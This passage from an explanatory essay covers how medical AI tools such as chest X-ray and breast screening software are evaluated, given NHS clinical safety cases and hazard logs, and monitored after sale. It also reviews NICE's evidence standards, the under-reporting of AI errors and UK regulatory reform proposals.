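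The comparison with drugs gets weaker when the software changes. A tablet of paracetamol is the same drug it was ten years ago, but MASAI tested version 1.7 of its software and there is now a version 2.1. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The share of interval cancers given that score hardly changed (44.5% against 45.0%). In MASAI the top score decided which women got a second reader, so an update can change who gets one. The new version is probably at least as good, but no trial of MASAI's size has tested it. If every update needed such a trial, the software would be out of date before the results came in. A retrospective study that runs both versions on the same stored mammograms is a reasonable compromise.

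"Equivalence" is also a weaker idea for software. A generic drug maker can show that the same substance reaches the blood in the same amounts. But two AI products with the same intended use may have learned different things from different patients, and the only way to find out is to test both.

The benefit of medical AI also depends on who uses it. Dodsworth and Lawrence found that AI seemed to help less experienced staff most, so a trial among trainees may overstate the benefit to consultants. Drugs depend on people too, since patients forget to take them, but a doctor's disagreement can cancel the effect of an AI's output and not that of a tablet. Harvey partly concedes this at the end of his essay, where he writes that "people and systems" deliver safe care and drugs don't. He returned to the point in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues,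 2025), a review he co-wrote, which traces failures to infrastructure and implementation as well as to the model. A trial of medical AI tests the software, its users and their workflow together, so its results apply a little less to a hospital that changes any of them.

### How NICE judges the evidence

NICE sets out how much evidence is enough in its evidence standards framework, which it introduced in 2018 and extended to AI in 2022. The framework sorts digital products into three tiers by what they do. Tier A covers software that helps the health service run, such as a rota system. Tier B covers products that inform people or help them communicate. Tier C covers products that prevent, diagnose or treat illness or guide a clinician's decisions, including the chest X-ray tool.

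The demands increase with the tier. A company in Tier C should show that its product delivers the benefits it claims and that those benefits appear in real use, using a comparison relevant to British care. For AI, NICE also asks about data quality, what the company has done about bias, the level of professional oversight, and how the company will track changes in performance. Companies use the framework voluntarily, and meeting it doesn't mean that NICE recommends the product.

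NICE has to assess a product before recommending it. Its early value assessments were a quick route for promising technologies that did not yet have enough evidence for a full assessment. NICE could allow limited use while companies collected specified data, or restrict a product to research. In 2025 it combined its separate programmes for devices, diagnostics and digital products under the name HealthTech, with assessments for early use, routine use and products the NHS already uses. The early-use assessments continue the approach of the early value assessments.

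One early value assessment covered almost the same tool as our example. NICE asked whether AI software should help clinicians look for lung cancer on chest X-rays of adults referred by their GP, and considered 14 products. Its outside reviewers looked for studies in those patients that compared clinicians using the software with clinicians working alone, but found none that met their criteria. The existing research on the products covered other patients or tested the software on its own.

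In September 2023 NICE concluded that the NHS needed more research before using the software for this purpose. Hospitals that already had it could keep using it only if they evaluated it and a clinician reviewed the images. NICE wanted to know how the software affected clinicians' decisions, the number of people sent for CT and the time to diagnosis. Companies could already sell these products, which illustrates why Harvey tells buyers to look beyond the certificate.

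### When less evidence will do

Good trials are slow. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. A small company might run out of money in that time, and patients who could have benefited would go without.

Some products don't need a trial. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that if software only takes a measurement that radiologists otherwise take by hand, showing that it measures accurately may be enough, and more studies would mainly push up the price. EU law allows a company to argue that clinical data are not appropriate for its device and to rely on laboratory tests instead, but the company has to justify this from the device's risks, how it interacts with the body and what the company claims for it. A company could probably do so for a tool that measures the length of a bone, but it would be much harder if the company claimed that its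 tool gets cancer patients diagnosed sooner.

In 2025, CORE-MD, a European research consortium, proposed a more systematic way to decide how much evidence an AI device needs. Its method gives the device a risk score based on how well established the link is between the software's output and the patient's condition, on the software's technical performance, and on its clinical performance. A device with a high score would need extensive clinical studies before approval. A company whose device scored lower could do less before approval if it collected more evidence after sale. This is sensible if the later evidence appears, but, as Antonissen and colleagues point out, companies don't have to publish it. A hospital that accepts limited evidence at the start would do well to require the later study in its contract.

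The size and length of a trial also depend on what it measures. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women because interval cancers affect fewer than two in every 1,000 and take up to two years to appear. A trial of the chest X-ray tool could measure the days between X-ray and CT scan, which would be known within weeks for every patient sent for a scan. A hospital could randomly assign X-rays to the ordinary queue or the reordered one and have a useful answer within months, though it would need far longer to learn whether patients lived longer as a result.

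## Making the tool safe in use and monitoring it

A tool that did well in a trial can still harm patients if a hospital installs it badly or stops checking it. The NHS in England tries to prevent this with two standards for managing clinical risk. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. They cover most health IT, from patient records to AI, and have included medical devices since 2018. A company that already manages its risks under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, must still meet DCB0129, according to the NHS's AI and Digital Regulations Service.

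### How the two standards work

The company first appoints a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, and writes a plan for how it will rate risks and which ones it will accept. The safety officer and the developers then work out how the software could harm a patient. They enter each hazard in a hazard log with its possible causes, and rate how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. If the risk is too high, they add controls, such as a change to the design or a warning in the training, and rate it again. The safety case is the argument and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company summarises it in a report for customers.

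The hospital then goes through the same steps for its own equipment, staff and patients, with its own safety officer. A company can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but every hospital needs its own, as Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025). The company and the hospital both have to review their logs when the software changes.

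The *UK Core Hazard Log*, which covers a set of rules for exchanging health data, shows how the ratings work. It has five levels of severity and five of likelihood, and each combination gives a risk score from 1 to 5. These are the scores for the two highest levels of severity, with death as the harm:

| Likelihood of the harm | One patient dies ("major") | Several patients die ("catastrophic") |
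|---|---|---|
| Very high | 5 | 5 |
| High | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 2 | 3 |

A risk score of 5 is unacceptable, and a 4 means the organisation must reduce the risk. It can accept a 3 only if reducing the risk further is impractical, and a 2 only if the cost of reducing it further outweighs the benefit.

### One missed cancer in two hazard logs

Suppose the chest X-ray tool fails to flag a patient's lung cancer. (The ratings and controls in this example are invented.) The maker's safety officer lists possible causes: a tumour hidden behind the heart, a blurred image, or a kind of patient rare in the training data. The severity is "major" because the X-ray stays in the ordinary queue, and the patient could die if doctors diagnose the cancer too late.

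The officer has to rate the likelihood of that death. It is much lower than the likelihood of a missed flag, because a radiologist will usually read the X-ray in time. But nobody knows yet how radiologists will treat images without a flag, so the officer cautiously starts at "high". The score is 4, so the company has to act.

The company changes the software to mark blurred images "not analysed". It also takes the word "normal" off the display and tells users which tumours the tool tends to miss. After tests in several hospitals, the officer lowers the likelihood to "low", which gives a score of 3. The company decides that it can't practically do more. Its safety case now depends on a radiologist reading every unflagged X-ray promptly, and the company states this assumption in the report.

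At our hospital that assumption is wrong. Unflagged X-rays can wait three weeks in winter, and the image archive sometimes drops the tool's flags when it is busy. The safety officer puts the likelihood back to "high" and the score back to 4. The hospital then sets a maximum wait of five days for any X-ray and checks each day that the tool has returned a result for every image it received. These two measures bring the score back down to 3. The officer might later justify a 2 if audits keep showing that radiologists read unflagged X-rays on time.

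The score also depends on how the officer describes the hazard. A tired radiologist may miss one patient's cancer, but a faulty update could make the tool miss the same kind of tumour in dozens of patients. That hazard would be "catastrophic" and would score 3 even if its likelihood were very low. A company that logs only a single missed cancer as the hazard gets a lower score.

### What a safety case does not prove

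A safety case does not show that a tool is accurate or improves care. A tool that flagged X-rays at random would be useless, but it could still get a low risk score in a hospital where radiologists read every image within a day, because a missing flag would hardly delay anyone.

The safety case may also be poor. Oskrochi and colleagues describe some that organisations had barely adapted from a template or had taken from another organisation. They add that safety officers typically qualify after only 9 to 12 hours of training. The standards also fit AI imperfectly. All 11 focus groups held in 2025 for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* identified gaps, including the governance of AI. According to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), existing frameworks also offer no consistent way to build transparency about a model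 into its safety case or hazard log.

Many digital tools used in the NHS have neither safety case. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, and 178 of them reported 14,747 deployments of digital tools of all kinds, not only AI. Of the 9,292 deployments with usable data, 17.3% had both safety cases and about 70% had neither. In the median organisation, 25.6% of tools had both, a higher share because organisations with many tools tended to do worse. The widely repeated claim that only about 25% of nearly 15,000 NHS deployments are fully assured comes from this study, but it wrongly applies the median organisation's figure to all deployments.

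A missing safety case doesn't show that a tool is dangerous, and some of these systems have run for years without known problems. But faults can go unnoticed for years. A coding error in one version of QRISK2, a tool for calculating the risk of heart disease, was missed from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. The study's figures come from organisations' own patchy records, and two of its four authors sell clinical safety services.

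The study describes the standards as mandatory, which overstates the legal duty a little. NHS bodies must currently "have regard to" them. Parliament has since strengthened this duty to "must comply", but NHS England expects to use that power only when it revises the standards. The 2018 versions were still active in August 2026, during a public consultation that closed on 11 September. The same researchers pointed out in a follow-up, which BMJ Group summarised, that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance.

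None of Harvey's five questions for buyers is about either standard. He was writing for buyers in several countries, so the omission doesn't show what he thinks of the standards. An English hospital that uses his list should also ask for the maker's safety case.

### When the control is a clinician

Many makers of medical AI rely mainly on clinicians to catch unsafe output. In Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* (2026), Ankeet Tanna, a consultant at Harvey's firm, calls this a "crutch" that lets manufacturers pass risk to their users and keep their products in a low risk class.

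The first problem is that the software can bias the radiologist. Suppose a radiologist working alone would find eight of every ten cancers that the software misses. If the absence of a flag makes the same radiologist relax and find only five, the number that both miss rises from two to five, although the hazard log would still list the same control.

Tanna also thinks makers are vague about what the clinician should do. A doctor might be meant to judge the case before looking at the AI's result, or only to look for obvious mistakes. If the maker doesn't say which, the doctor may be liable for acting on the software's error. Doctors who always work with the software may also lose the skill they need to correct it. Checking takes time too, which is a problem for a product sold as a way to save time. The burden grows when a hospital has several AI tools with different weaknesses.

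These are plausible risks, but their size depends on the tool and how a hospital uses it. In the MASAI breast screening trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, with the same specificity. So clinicians and software can work well together, at least in a carefully designed programme. A company that lists the clinician as a safety control should test this, for example by giving radiologists some deliberately wrong results and counting how many they correct.

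Tanna suggests three ways forward. Makers could design tools that clinicians use as they work, so that checking isn't an extra step at the end. They could let the software finish some cases by itself while people audit a sample. An example is a tool from Oxipit, a Hardian client, which reports normal chest X-rays and takes them off the radiologists' list. Or makers could gather enough evidence to claim that clinicians can "rely" on the output, as Tanna says Skin Analytics has done.

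Auditing a random sample is a weak check when mistakes are rare. Suppose an AI tool signs off 10,000 X-rays a year as normal and ten of them show cancer. If radiologists recheck a random 5%, there is about a 60% chance that the sample will include none of the ten. The hospital would learn more by starting from every new diagnosis of lung cancer and checking how the tool classified the patient's earlier X-rays.

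### Why so few people report AI errors

In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* (2026), Hardian Health looked for signs of such mistakes in US safety records. The article is in the first person, but its text doesn't name the writer, so its conclusions are the firm's and not necessarily Harvey's.

The writer started with the FDA's list of just over 1,500 AI devices and used Hardian's database to search for adverse events and recalls involving stand-alone AI software. An adverse event report describes a suspected problem with a device, and anyone can file one. A recall is a correction or removal of a device that breaks FDA law, and can be as minor as a software update.

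Ten of the FDA's product codes, which group similar devices, had no adverse events or recalls. They cover 244 devices, including 83 that alert doctors to urgent scans and 32 that look for signs of cancer. The article calls all 244 radiology devices, but 18 are for endoscopy of the gut and two are for pathology slides. Another ten codes had 388 adverse events and 55 recalls between them, and three accounted for 379 of the events.

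A high number of reports can be a good sign. The maker of RayStation, a radiotherapy planning tool, reported small issues more than 90 times. HeartFlow, whose software simulates blood flow in the heart, reported possible missed disease that it had found in its own reviews.

Hardian's result is compatible with those of two studies published in 2025, though they seem to give a different picture. One found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices, and the other found 489 adverse events affecting 36 of 691. In each study, more than 90% of the devices had no recorded problem of the kind it counted. Both covered AI-enabled devices in general, including scanners and other equipment with AI built in. Such equipment can fail for reasons unrelated to the algorithm, and staff notice a broken machine more easily than a missed tumour. Hardian looked only at stand-alone software, and its figure of 244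 comes from codes that it grouped together because they had no reports.

Hardian considers three explanations for the zeros: nobody uses the products, they never fail, or nobody reports the failures. It chooses the third, which is probably right because radiologists do use these tools and no diagnostic software is perfect. Its main evidence about users is its claim that any radiologist will say they have seen AI make mistakes, which is believable but isn't survey data.

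A hypothetical screening programme illustrates how many errors there might be. It uses AI on 100,000 people, of whom 800 have cancer. With a sensitivity of 90%, the software flags 720 of them and misses 80. Doctors catch some of the missed cancers, but other patients are diagnosed only after they develop symptoms, perhaps at a different hospital, where nobody connects the cancer with the software. If ten patients came to serious harm and someone reported each case, this one programme would produce ten more reports than all 244 devices have received.

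### Whether a missed cancer has to be reported

Hardian's writer thinks a missed cancer should surely count as a reportable event, but the law is less clear. US hospitals and manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again.

US rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A company could argue that software with a stated sensitivity of 90% is performing as intended when it misses one cancer in ten. A separate duty to report deaths and serious injuries can apply even without a malfunction. But someone has to decide that the software contributed, and the hospital may blame a radiologist who also missed the tumour. So the zeros suggest that people don't treat missed cancers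 as reportable, but can't show how often anyone broke the law.

The Royal College of Radiologists gives British hospitals simpler advice. Its *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) treats any event as an adverse incident if it caused or almost caused an injury, or affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. A missed flag that delayed a diagnosis therefore counts, whatever error rate the maker has stated. The college tells departments to report such incidents to the MHRA, for example through its Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the vendor is involved.

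Reporting each miss separately would still be a poor way to monitor software, because 80 reports from our screening programme would only confirm what is on the label. Regulators need to know when the number of misses rises to 120, so someone has to count them.

### Who does the counting

Under the rules that Great Britain tightened in June 2025, the maker does most of the monitoring. It must have a surveillance plan for each device and actively collect data on how the device performs. It must report most serious incidents to the MHRA within 15 days, down from 30, and report significant increases in less serious ones. Makers of devices above Class I must write regular safety update reports. For Class I devices, which include much British medical software, the maker writes a simpler report at least every three years and sends it to the MHRA only on request.

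Harvey's guide for buyers says that, to monitor its software well, a company may need to check the software's sensitivity and specificity at least once a year in various places. These checks would show whether performance has drifted or doctors are using the product for a purpose it wasn't meant for. For his hypothetical diabetes test, the hospital would have to supply anonymised details of patients' age and sex, medical history, reason for testing and eventual diagnosis. Most hospitals don't routinely collect all this, so they would need new systems and staff time. Monitoring is harder still for software that predicts whether a patient will die within five years, because the hospital has to follow each patient for that long to check the prediction.

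One hospital may not have enough cases either. If it screened 10,000 people a year at the same cancer rate as our programme, it would see about 80 cancers. With so few, software whose true sensitivity was 90% could easily score from 83% to 97% by chance. The hospital couldn't reliably detect a fall to 85%, so makers need to pool results from several hospitals.

A hospital can notice some problems sooner by tracking things other than sensitivity. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that departments track how often radiologists disagree with the AI, whether it processes every relevant image, and whether results change after an update or a new scanner. It wants one named person to be responsible. Since October 2024, hospitals have also had to keep a list of software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation, including the version in use. Without that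 list, a hospital might not know which update came before a series of missed cancers.

Hardian's article suggests a button inside each product that lets users report an error with one click, linked directly to the regulator's system. This would help with errors that a doctor notices, but not with a missed cancer that is found two years later in another hospital, so regular audits matter more. The article also suggests that US regulators consider making periodic safety reports compulsory, as they are in the EU.

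The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare made broader proposals for the UK in September 2026. It wants continuous monitoring throughout a device's life and a public, searchable source of safety information that includes adverse incidents, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). New AI models could also get provisional authorisation, which the commission compares to a learner driver's L-plates, and be used under close supervision until proven. The commission also recommended a better Yellow Card scheme and fines for manufacturers that break the rules, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

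Harvey and the commission's chair, Alastair Denniston, are co-authors of *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026). A public record would let a hospital see whether others had reported problems with a tool. But if hospitals and makers reported as little as they do in the US, the record would show no problems for most products.

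Hardian Health asks whether the government's acceptance of the recommendations will bring reform. Much depends on people outside the MHRA. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the commission, said the "real test" was whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed. The commission wants contracts between makers and hospitals to set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments. A hospital buying the chest X-ray tool could put these terms in its contract now, and specify who pays for collecting the follow-up data.
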